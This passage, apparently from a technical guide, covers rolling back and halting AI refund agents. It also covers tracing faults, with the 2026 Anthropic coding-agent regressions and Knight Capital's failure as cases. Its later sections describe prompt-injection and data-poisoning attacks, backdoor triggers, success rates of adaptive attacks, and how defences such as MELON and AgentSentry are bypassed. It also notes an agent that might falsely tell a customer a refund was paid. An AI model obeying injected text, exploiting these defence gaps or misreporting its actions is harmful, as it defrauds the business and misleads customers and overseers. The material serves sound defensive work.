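A new version usually contains more than one change. Suppose version 42 has a new line in its prompt, a lower reasoning setting and a new tool for looking up return terms. After rolling back, the retailer will want to know which change caused the problem so it can keep the others.

In an ablation, engineers remove one part at a time and repeat the same tests. They would run the replay test on the complete version 42 and then on three variants, each lacking one of the changes. If the failure rate falls from 12% to 1% only in the variant without the prompt line, the failure depends on that line.

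Ablation can mislead when more than one change matters. If the prompt line and the lower reasoning setting can each cause the failure alone, it will persist when either one is removed, and the team may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. Adding the changes to version 41 one at a time would show that each causes the failure. But if the failure requires both changes, adding them one at a time will show no problem, while removing either will stop the failure. The safest plan is to test both additions and removals. For three changes, this takes eight groups of tests, including the two complete versions, which covers every combination. For ten changes, it takes 22 groups, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

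This only works if engineers can reproduce the failure. If they can't, they can look for the release whose timing and location best match the failures. Microsoft built a service called Gandalf to do this for its Azure cloud. Li and colleagues describe its use on conventional software from before language-model agents, so their results are useful mainly as history, but the method is still worth knowing.

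Gandalf first groups similar error messages into kinds of fault. It forecasts how often each kind should occur from the previous 30 days and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. Each fault then counts as a vote for every component that engineers had recently updated on the same machine. It counts as a veto against a component that they updated only afterwards, since that update can't have caused it. The score for a component is

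score = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Here Pᵢ is the number of votes in time window i, and B is the number of vetoes. The four windows are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since the update. Their weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most. With 30 votes and no vetoes in a window, the logarithm is about 3.4. With 14 vetoes it drops to about 0.1, because much of the trouble predates the update.

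Gandalf also checks where a fault occurs. It divides the number of faulty machines that had received the update by the number of all machines with that fault. In the evaluation, it ignored an update if the result was below 0.8. It then reduced the scores of older updates, selected the component with the highest score, and used a separate classifier to decide whether the damage was serious enough to stop the rollout. A fast analysis used an hour of data from before the update and an hour from after it, and gave a decision in about five minutes. A slower analysis covered 30 days of data to catch faults that took longer to appear, and took about three hours.

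Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018 in updates to the software underneath customers' virtual machines, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of bad rollouts caught. They based the 100% on the absence of any high-impact outage from a bad rollout, so smaller faults may have gone unnoticed. For the services that manage those machines, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. Gandalf raised 39 alarms for these services, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of about 95% on the usual definition. The reported 99.8% is consistent with the share of approvals that were correct, since Gandalf approved about 1,160 rollouts and two of them were faulty.

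These are good results, but cloud software usually produces an error message when it fails, while a refund agent that pays the wrong customer finishes normally. The retailer itself would have to define which faults to count, and the test's result would depend on that definition. If it counts all wrong decisions, six come from version 42 and 198 from version 41, so version 42's share is 3% and Gandalf's test would not flag it. If it counts only refunds paid after the return period, it might find four from version 42 and none from version 41.

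Gandalf could also identify the wrong update as the cause. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble. Faults appeared when a later update to different software used the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to the later update. In another case, a team dismissed a correct warning as unrelated to its release and asked to continue, then found the fault in its own code after a second warning in the next group of regions.

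### Anthropic's three overlapping changes

Anthropic had neither a clear error message nor a single suspect in spring 2026, when users complained about its coding agent. According to Anthropic, the three changes behind the complaints were in service at these times:

| Change | In service | Users affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Reverted |
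| Old reasoning mistakenly cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Those on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who resumed a session after more than an hour | Bug fixed |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Those on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Reverted |

The dates help explain why this looked like one broad decline. A user who chose high effort by hand and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until 16 April. Another who kept the default and often left sessions idle for long periods would have been affected by two faults at once for almost two weeks. When Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, that user's agent was still losing its reasoning, so the fix could easily have seemed not to work. The current release then contained none of the three changes for a few days before quality fell again. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March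 but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

Testing failed in a different way each time, though it's not clear that it failed at all for the change to reasoning effort. Those tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic judged a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. The company added notices and an easier way to change the setting, but most people kept the default.

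The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, a state that many tests would never reach. A display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queuing also made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The bug probably also explains seemingly unrelated complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Because the bug deleted reasoning, each request no longer matched the copy of earlier input that Anthropic had saved to avoid processing it again.

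The prompt change limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. The tests before release were too narrow to reveal the 3% drop. Engineers found it later by ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time.

A 3% drop on one evaluation among several could be chance. The drop appeared on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic did not give the number of tasks. For an agent that normally solves 70% of tasks, a fall to 67% would reach two standard errors only after about 1,900 independent tasks on each version of the prompt. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it on an older prompt might have found nothing.

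Anthropic reverted two of the changes because they had good settings to return to. It fixed the bug and kept the time-saving feature. Rolling back the 26 March release would presumably have stopped the forgetting sooner, but someone would first have had to suspect that release.

The company has since promised to test each model more broadly whenever it edits the prompt, to have more staff use the public version, and to use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the agent less capable. A gradual rollout would have kept some users on the old version while others used the new one, allowing a comparison that the complaints did not. Detecting a 3% drop would still have required a good measure of quality and thousands of sessions, and engineers would have missed the bug if they looked only at new sessions.

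Outside evidence is consistent with this account but adds little certainty. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing it first. InfoQ also cites a user who said that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the revert. These may have been different instructions, so the claim is only weak evidence that the revert failed, but engineers should still check what is actually running after any rollback.

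### When the old version is unsafe

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital did not know what software it was running, and its attempt at a rollback made a very expensive failure worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details.

Knight's code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. The company had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades, which had determined when Power Peg stopped, and never tested the function again.

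From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with the reused flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had a working count. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

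While the system kept trading, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more orders activated the faulty function.

It was understandable to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on the first day of the new programme. But the previous version was safe only as long as nobody used the flag, and now customers' orders were using it. Knight had installed the code in stages but started the programme on all the servers on the same morning, so it never had a small canary of live orders to watch. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

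The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the losses, and that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Recording which software version produced each order would also have helped, since all the bad orders initially came from one server.

An old version can become unsafe to restore when a newer version changes the format of saved data. Suppose version 42 starts saving refund amounts in pence, while version 41 expects pounds. After a rollback, version 41 could read a saved refund of 1,250 pence as £1,250. A common precaution is to first release a version that can read both formats, and to start writing the new format only once that version has become the known-good one.

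The supplier may also have withdrawn the model that version 41 uses. AI Engineer recommends preparing an alternative model that engineers can select through a flag. This keeps the agents working, but version 41's prompt with a different model is effectively a new version. The retailer should test that combination before an emergency, because otherwise the rollback would be another untested release.

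### What survives a rollback

Turning the flag back doesn't clear caches, which store earlier answers for reuse. AI Engineer warns that a cache in front of a model can keep returning responses to the old prompt after a flag has changed. The retailer could then get answers from version 42 in runs recorded as version 41. Engineers can avoid this by storing the version with each cached answer and reusing the answer only for that version.

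A rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. As Lonkar notes, it restores the agent's configuration, but some actions outside the system are irreversible. If version 42 had reached all customers with a 3% failure rate, it would have made 400 extra wrong decisions a day. In the five minutes that AWS allows for a rollback, the agent would run only about 70 times and make one or two extra mistakes. Almost all the harm comes before anyone decides to roll back, so the retailer gains more from noticing the fault a few hours earlier than from rolling back faster.

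Some refunds may still be waiting in a payment queue, where staff can cancel them. Half-finished runs need particular care because version 41 might repeat a payment that version 42 already made. Gupta and colleagues require every tool that takes an action to be safe to call twice. The refund agents' payment tool could meet this requirement by rejecting a second payment for the same request.

Memory is the hardest part to restore. During a two-day canary at 1%, version 42 handles 400 of 40,000 runs. If each memory entry records which version wrote it, engineers can find and remove what those 400 runs added. Without that record, they may have to restore the whole memory from before the rollout and lose two days of useful entries from the other 39,600 runs. Even with the record, they could miss some bad content, because version 41 may have read a bad entry and copied its content into a new one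 labeled as version 41's.

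## Tracing poisoned data and injected instructions

If the retailer rolls back to version 41 and the wrong refunds continue, its engineers have to find out what the agents are reading. How they search depends on the type of hostile input. An injected instruction acts when an agent reads it, while poisoned data acts through something the retailer or its model supplier stores, such as a document index, the agents' memory or a model's training data.

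### How long each kind of hostile input lasts

| Where the hostile input is | How long it has an effect | Why a prompt or code rollback leaves it in place | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message, email or web page that an agent reads during a run | Until the session ends, and again whenever an agent reads the same text | The old version reads the same text | Blocking the sender or page and ending open sessions |
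| A document index | Until someone deletes or replaces the entry | Both versions search the same index | Deleting the document and its indexed pieces, or restoring an earlier index |
| Agent memory | Until someone deletes the entry and anything agents derived from it | Both versions use the same memory | Purging those entries or restoring an earlier memory |
| Training data | As long as the model is in service | The model's weights stay the same | Returning to a model from before the poisoning, or retraining without the bad data |

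A document index holds pieces of documents, each with a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning. When an agent needs return terms, the software finds the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Deleting the product sheet may leave its pieces in the index, so engineers have to remove both. They also have to stop the supplier's feed from delivering the same sheet the next morning.

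Dehghantanha lists other places where attacks can leave traces: files in an agent's workspace, access tokens, messages between agents and the update channels of plug-ins. If a refund agent obeyed a hidden instruction on Tuesday and gave away an access token, deleting the instruction on Wednesday wouldn't stop anyone from using the token. The retailer would have to revoke it.

Poisoned training data is the one case in which a rollback can help, but only if it restores a model from before the poisoning. Suppose the retailer fine-tuned its model by training it further on its own past refund cases, some of which an attacker had planted. If versions 41 and 42 both use that model, switching between them doesn't remove the effects of the poisoning.

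*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examined how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model. The models tested had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In these tests, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 on the largest.

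The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, so the retailer couldn't count on a larger set of past cases to dilute the planted ones. But the experiment measured how many documents it took to poison a model once they were in the training data, and an attacker would still have to get them there. The leading commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and whether the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale is uncertain.

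The attacks in this study create backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoor could mislead the retailer's version-by-input test, because versions 41 and 42 would both fail on requests that contain the trigger and do well on the rest, just as they would with a bad document. Engineers could then search the document store for days and find nothing. Running the same requests on an unrelated model would help tell the two causes apart, since that model should not respond to the trigger.

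### How often current models obey injected instructions

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks written by people in a public contest, the Gray Swan Arena, now succeed less than 1% of the time when testers reuse them on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team then built a stronger attacker and got much higher rates.

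They made 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to do a job for a user, and the attacker controls part of the last tool's output. The attacker's aim is to make the agent call an unrelated tool with exactly the right arguments. Sixteen attacking agents work on each scenario in teams of two, share notes, and see how close each attempt came. Each agent has 20 attempts, or 320 in all. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded was:

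| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures measure how often a persistent attacker with good feedback finds a hidden line that works, which is much easier than getting any one line in a product sheet to work. The 34% for Gemini 4 Argon comes from only 100 scenarios, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 25% to 44%. The attacker's ability made a large difference, since weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts.

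Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. In a separate test, they left those defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, using another model as the attacker and allowing about 25 attempts. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. This suggests that outside defences help, but it doesn't show by how much, because the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts differed between the two tests.

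The attacker's goals in the main test were harmless in themselves, such as logging someone's blood pressure. This makes the results more relevant to the refund agents, because paying a refund is also an ordinary action. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has no particular reason to refuse to pay a refund.

### Running the agent again without the user's request

One way to find an injected instruction is to take away the user's request and see whether the agent still wants to do the same thing. If a refund agent proposes a payment when no customer has asked for one, something it read probably told it to pay. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a check that runs before each action:

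1. The agent reads its tools' output and chooses its next tool call, but the software doesn't carry the call out yet.
2. The software joins everything the tools have returned so far into one text.
3. It gives this text to the same model with a neutral task in place of the user's request. The task is to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
4. It records the tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run and keeps them for later steps.
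5. It compares the agent's real call with every recorded one and stops the run if any pair is too similar.

For the comparison, an embedding model turns each call into a list of numbers. If φ(c) is the list for the real call and φ(h) the list for a recorded one, their similarity is

sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| × |φ(h)|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and Zhu and colleagues raise the alarm when it exceeds 0.8. They keep earlier masked calls because the agent may finish the customer's task before it turns to the attacker's, while the masked run has no customer's task to finish and so can make the attacker's calls sooner. They compare only the tool calls because the accompanying text varies too much. When they compared the text as well, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

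Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, which had 629 attack cases at the time. With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate across four styles of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. The masked runs roughly doubled the cost of model calls. MELON also stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, and Zhu and colleagues regard those tasks as real security risks.

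The MELON paper also examines 66 attacks that the method missed. In 73% of them, the attacker wanted the agent to say something to the user, which required no tool call. MELON would therefore be unlikely to detect a hidden line that made refund agents recommend an expensive replacement.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers use n different neutral tasks, and harmless runs have an average similarity of μ. The chance that the average score passes an alarm threshold θ is then at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). For 100 tasks, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, this is about 0.034% (the paper gives 0.018%). The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the formula assumes that the scores are independent. Here they all come from one model reading the same text, so a line that misleads one masked run may well mislead the others.

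A MELON alarm also doesn't identify the guilty document. If the agent had read six documents, engineers could repeat the masked run with one document at a time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe a method that looks for the exact passage. Each time a tool returns something, their software saves the agent's state and prepares four replays, in which the model proposes actions but nothing carries them out:

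| | Tool output as received | Tool output with suspect passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| **User's real request** | Does the agent propose the action? | Does it still propose the action? |
| **A question about hidden control** | Which passages try to direct the agent, and towards what? | Does that direction disappear? |

The question in the bottom row asks the model to quote any passage that tries to control it, and the software removes those passages while keeping the rest. The most informative comparison is along the top row:

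score = (share of replays with the action, original text) − (share with the action, cleaned text)

If the agent proposes a payment after reading the original product sheet but not after reading the cleaned one, the score is 1 and the removed passage probably caused the payment. If it proposes the payment both times, the score is 0. AgentSentry also watches for a gradual shift over three successive tool outputs. After an alarm, it lets the agent continue with the cleaned text. In an ablation on office tasks, stopping the run was just as safe, but agents completed only 55% of users' tasks, compared with 92% when they were allowed to continue.

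Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared several defences on a newer AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. These are their results for GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of attack, with *AttriGuard* included because it also reruns the agent with weakened outside text:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.17% | 50.40% | 0% |
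| MELON | 0.95% | 30.25% | 23.71% |
| AttriGuard | 4.15% | 72.29% | 25.77% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.13% | 2.06% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues built AgentSentry, the system that did best, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. They also report a false-alarm rate for MELON more than double that in MELON's own paper, which may be because they used a different model version or set up the defence differently. No attacks succeeded against AgentSentry with two other models either, but with 949 cases the true rate could still be as high as 0.39%. An agent using AgentSentry took about twice as long as an undefended one and, on harmless tasks, used two and a half times as many tokens.

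The delay would matter less if the retailer used these methods to investigate recorded failures while its agents were stopped. It would also have time for more replays. AgentSentry uses one per condition, which can miss an instruction that works only sometimes. If a hidden instruction works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it fails in all of 20 replays. Engineers would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

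### Legitimate data that looks like an attack

An agent's action can depend on outside text for good reasons. In an example from *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The transfer depends on the lookup, but the user chose the recipient.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases of this sort. In each, they moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool's output and left everything else the same. They measured how strongly the action depended on each source, using the kind of score some defences rely on. In all 24 cases, the harmless move made the action look more like an attack. On average, it changed the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did.

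They also tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the matching unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, and because the cases were deliberately difficult, the rates don't estimate how AttriGuard would perform in ordinary use. But the results show that evidence of influence isn't enough to prove an attack.

This is a serious problem for refund agents, because every correct refund depends on an order record and return terms. Engineers who remove only the suspected instruction and keep the sheet's facts still need to check separately whether the customer's request and the retailer's policy justified the payment.

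In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's internal signals whether it was treating text as an instruction or as data. But changing such signals affected the agent's next action only at certain places in the text and certain depths in the model. A signal that marks a passage as an instruction therefore doesn't prove that the passage caused the payment. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer using a hosted model doesn't have.

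### How attackers adapt

A low attack success rate on a benchmark is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacks were fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attacks that adapted to the results of earlier attempts. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that try to keep the model's attention on trusted text, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

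Masked re-execution has the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences on two small models. MELON was among the defences that did best against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against that group up to 50% of the time. One likely reason is that an attacker who knows the method can write an instruction that takes effect only when a user's request is present. The masked run would then propose nothing, and the software would have nothing to compare.

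AgentSentry has had a less demanding test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote 36 attacks aimed at its own mechanisms. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of the 19. This is encouraging, but Kurakin and colleagues allow up to 320 attempts on a single scenario, and a search of that kind would probably find more gaps. AgentSentry also did worse in longer runs, where the hostile text had to survive for many steps, pass through memory or combine with other text. In those runs, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

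The two attacks that got past AgentSentry in the smaller test are especially relevant to the retailer. Both supplied a false but plausible recipient as ordinary data, without any instruction, and the agent used it. A product sheet with a false 300-day return period would work the same way. Removing instructions from that sheet would leave the false entry in place, so engineers would have to find the entry itself.

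### Tracing a bad decision to stored items

Early work on this problem dealt with training data. *Poison Forensics*, by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), sorts a model's training examples into clusters and repeatedly discards the clusters that seem harmless, until a small suspicious set is left. This requires access to the training data and the model's internals. The supplier of a hosted model might be able to do it, but the retailer could only switch to another model.

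Document stores are easier to search because the retailer can see what the agent retrieved. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual name for looking up documents and adding them to a model's input. Their system, RAGForensics, works as follows:

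1. It retrieves the five stored texts most relevant to the question.
2. For each text, it asks a language model whether the text pushes towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. It sets aside the texts that do and retrieves again from what remains.
4. It repeats this until it has five texts that pass.
5. It asks the original question again without the suspect texts. If the answer is still the same wrong one, the cause is probably the model and not the store.

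Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three collections of questions and documents (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO), using three kinds of poisoning and 50 wrong answers for each combination. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of good texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. A version of *Poison Forensics* they adapted to the task missed as many as 63.3% of poisoned texts, though it did well when the poisoned text contained an instruction.

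The search should take little compute. If the first five texts are all poisoned and the next five are clean, it takes ten model calls. Tracing 200 wrong refunds would then take about 2,000 calls, which is few compared with the retailer's 20,000 runs a day.

But even a low false-positive rate can do damage in a large store. If engineers checked 2,000 documents, five of them poisoned, a 2.7% rate would mean flagging about 54 good documents along with the bad ones. Keeping flagged documents away from the agents until a person has looked at them would be safer than deleting them automatically.

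Some of those mistakes would be hard to avoid, because the method tests whether a text supports the wrong answer, not whether the text is false. If an agent applies a mattress's 300-day return period to a lamp, RAGForensics could flag the mattress sheet even though it is accurate. The retailer would have to compare the sheet with the supplier's original or an earlier copy.

RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of poisoned texts under two adaptive attacks. One attack added a false claim about the text's purpose, and the other inserted the correct answer. However, Zhang, Xin and colleagues designed both attacks themselves, and neither used the kind of long automated search that broke many other defences. Their method also assumes that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. It can't trace poisoning that produces random errors, because the wrong answer then gives too little information about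 which text caused it.

A flagged document may be mostly accurate and useful. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) therefore proposes tracing a wrong answer to the passage that caused it, and then to the exact characters within that passage. This would let the retailer correct one line of a product sheet and keep the facts its agents need.

Memory makes the search longer. Suppose an agent pays a bad claim on Friday, and engineers trace the error to a memory entry that another agent wrote on Tuesday. Deleting the entry keeps it from misleading agents again but leaves in place whatever the second agent had read. Engineers need to know which run wrote the entry so they can replay that run too.

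If Tuesday's run had many steps, Shah's replay software could help find the one that mattered. It has the agent repeat one step several times and measures how much the range of outcomes changes. Repeating an early step also changes everything after it, so the software includes a rule for separating the step's own effect from those later changes. Shah checked the method on artificial cases with known answers, which is a reasonable start, but real incidents are harder. Once engineers have found the step, they can replay it with each document cleaned in turn. If the bad memory entry disappears only when they remove one line from a product sheet, that line is probably the source of Friday's refund.

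## Halting a class of agents

Tracing a wrong refund to its source can take days, and the agents may keep paying bad claims in the meantime. Halting the class prevents this only if the retailer picks the right agents and also stops the work they have already begun.

### Which agents belong in the class

Suppose the retailer runs four kinds of agent:

| Agents | Template | Can pay customers | Read supplier documents | Model |
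|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Customer service | Yes | Yes | A |
| Delivery complaints | Customer service | Yes | No | A |
| Product questions | Customer service | No | Yes | B |
| Stock orders | Purchasing | No | Yes | B |

Each column groups the agents differently. If an altered product sheet is causing the wrong refunds, halting the customer service template would stop the delivery agents, which don't read the sheet. It would also leave the stock agents running, and a false pack size in the same sheet could make them order ten times too much. The right class to halt is the three kinds of agent that read supplier documents, even though they come from two templates.

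In general, the class should be every agent exposed to the suspected source of the failure. If the supplier of model A has changed the model, the class is the refund and delivery agents. If someone has stolen the payment tool's credential, the class is everything that uses that credential, possibly including ordinary software.

Agents can be exposed to a fault indirectly. If the delivery agents read the memory where refund agents record past cases, they could pick up a false return period without opening a product sheet. They should then stop too, at least until engineers have checked the memory. If all of a company's agents share one memory, the company may have to treat them as a single class.

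The retailer needs a register of what each kind of agent reads and can do, preferably one that software builds from the agents' actual configuration. Without it, engineers could easily forget during an incident that the stock agents read product sheets.

Engineers also learn little about the cause of a failure from a halt. If the retailer stops its refund agents, wrong refunds fall to zero whether the fault was in version 42, the product sheet or the model. Engineers could mistake that drop for proof that they halted the right class, even though the stock agents were still misreading the same sheet.

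### Where a stop can act

A request waits in a queue, starts a run, passes through the agent's loop and ends in tool calls. A stop at one of these points does not halt work that has already passed it.

| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| New runs | Requests that arrive after the stop | Queued requests and runs already under way |
| Queued work | Waiting requests, retries, scheduled jobs and unsent payments | Runs already under way |
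| Running loops | The next step of each run | A tool call already sent, and child agents that don't check the same signal |
| Tool calls | Every action that passes through the control point | Tools that agents can reach by another route |
| Credentials | New access to protected systems | Access already issued, until it expires |

The number of runs in progress is the rate at which they start multiplied by how long each one lasts. At 20,000 runs a day, about 14 start every minute, so if each takes three minutes, about 42 are in progress at once. If 500 more requests are waiting, a stop that only rejects new requests still allows about 540 decisions.

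Retries can undo a halt, because queue software often restarts a job that ended unexpectedly and may treat a halted run as a crash. The halt should therefore mark each job as held.

An agent's software can check for a stop signal before every step, but a run waiting for a slow tool won't check until the tool replies. Killing the process is faster, but it may stop the run partway through an action, for example after a bank has received a payment but before the agent has recorded it.

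The most useful place to stop the refund agents is a gateway, software that every tool call must pass through. It can refuse payments even if an agent has followed a hidden instruction, because the block doesn't depend on the model's behavior. The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't read the list of halted classes. Refusing payments is safer, but then a fault in the list stops all refunds. The retailer should block payments at the gateway first, then hold the queue and end the running loops.

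Financial regulators already require firms to be able to cancel work in progress. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A firm needs this information to cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

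Cancelling orders in an emergency can't reverse completed trades, and it achieves little if the algorithm immediately sends new orders. The retailer would similarly have to block new refunds as well as cancel unsent ones.

### Narrower stops

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline because one feature malfunctions. It recommends switching off individual tools at the gateway instead, which doesn't require a new release of the agent.

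The agent then needs a fallback, such as drafting refund decisions for staff. If the retailer switches off the payment tool without defining one, the agent may retry the payment repeatedly or tell the customer that the money is on its way. AWS advises teams to test that fallbacks give acceptable results and don't crash, and to monitor how often agents use them.

Engineers can also withdraw the supplier documents, although anything already copied into open sessions or memory will remain. Without them, agents may guess the return terms, so the fallback should send those cases to staff.

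Stopping a single agent makes sense when the problem is particular to that agent, such as a stolen credential or a false entry in its private memory. Stopping one refund agent does little about a bad product sheet, because all the other refund agents read the same sheet.

In read-only mode, an agent can look things up but can't change anything. The retailer has to decide what counts as a change. A message promising a refund creates an obligation even if no money moves, and a new memory entry may mislead later runs. A web search can also send a customer's details outside the company in the search terms.

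Human approval keeps the service going but takes a lot of labour. Spending two minutes on each of 20,000 decisions a day would take staff about 670 hours, or about 95 people working seven hours each. If engineers know which sheet is suspect and 5% of requests involve it, staff would have 1,000 decisions to check, which would take about five people. The reviewers also need an independent copy of the return terms, because they will probably approve the claim if the agent shows them the altered sheet as its evidence.

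### Graduated containment in MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, arrange partial stops in order of severity. They worry that stopping an agent abruptly could do damage of its own, for example if a trading agent has bought shares and not yet made the trade that offsets the risk. They propose four levels, which would affect the refund agents roughly as follows:

| Level | What it does | Effect on a refund agent |
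|---|---|---|
| State-preserving monitoring | Records more and asks people to check high-risk decisions | Large refunds wait for approval |
| Planning intervention | Lets the current task finish but blocks new plans and goals until someone has reviewed them | The refund in progress still goes out |
| Tool restriction | Withdraws some tools or replaces them with safer versions | The agent drafts decisions but can't pay |
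| Execution isolation | Moves the agent to an environment with simulated tools | Payments appear to succeed but no money moves |

Wang and colleagues keep outright termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain.

The second level suits a trading agent that must finish a pair of trades, but it suits refund agents poorly because the task they would finish is the payment. The retailer should go straight to the third level and withdraw the payment tool, since spending ten minutes at each of the first two would let about 280 more runs start.

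Isolation can also mislead customers. An agent that receives a simulated confirmation may report that the refund has been paid, so the retailer would have to intercept the agent's messages and keep its memory entries out of the shared store.

In MI9, an agent's capabilities help determine how severe the response is. People score each agent from 0 to 3 on 12 capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it keeps from one session to the next). The index is

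ARI = ⅓ × Σ (sum of the four scores in a group / 12)

which is the total score divided by 36. If the refund agents scored 6 for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 7 for continuity, the index would be 16/36, or 0.44. This puts them in the second of four tiers, which runs from 0.25 to 0.50. Agents in higher tiers get stricter containment for the same violation.

The index does not directly measure how much harm a mistake could do, so raising the refund limit from £50 to £5,000 might leave all 12 scores unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that organisations also consider financial exposure and how hard an action is to reverse, but they leave each organisation to build that part of the model.

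The evidence for MI9 is thin. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which involved no attack. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs, and a language model calculated the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations and blocked 57.8% of attempts before they were complete. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools with a policy checker blocked 11.6% and 2.0%.

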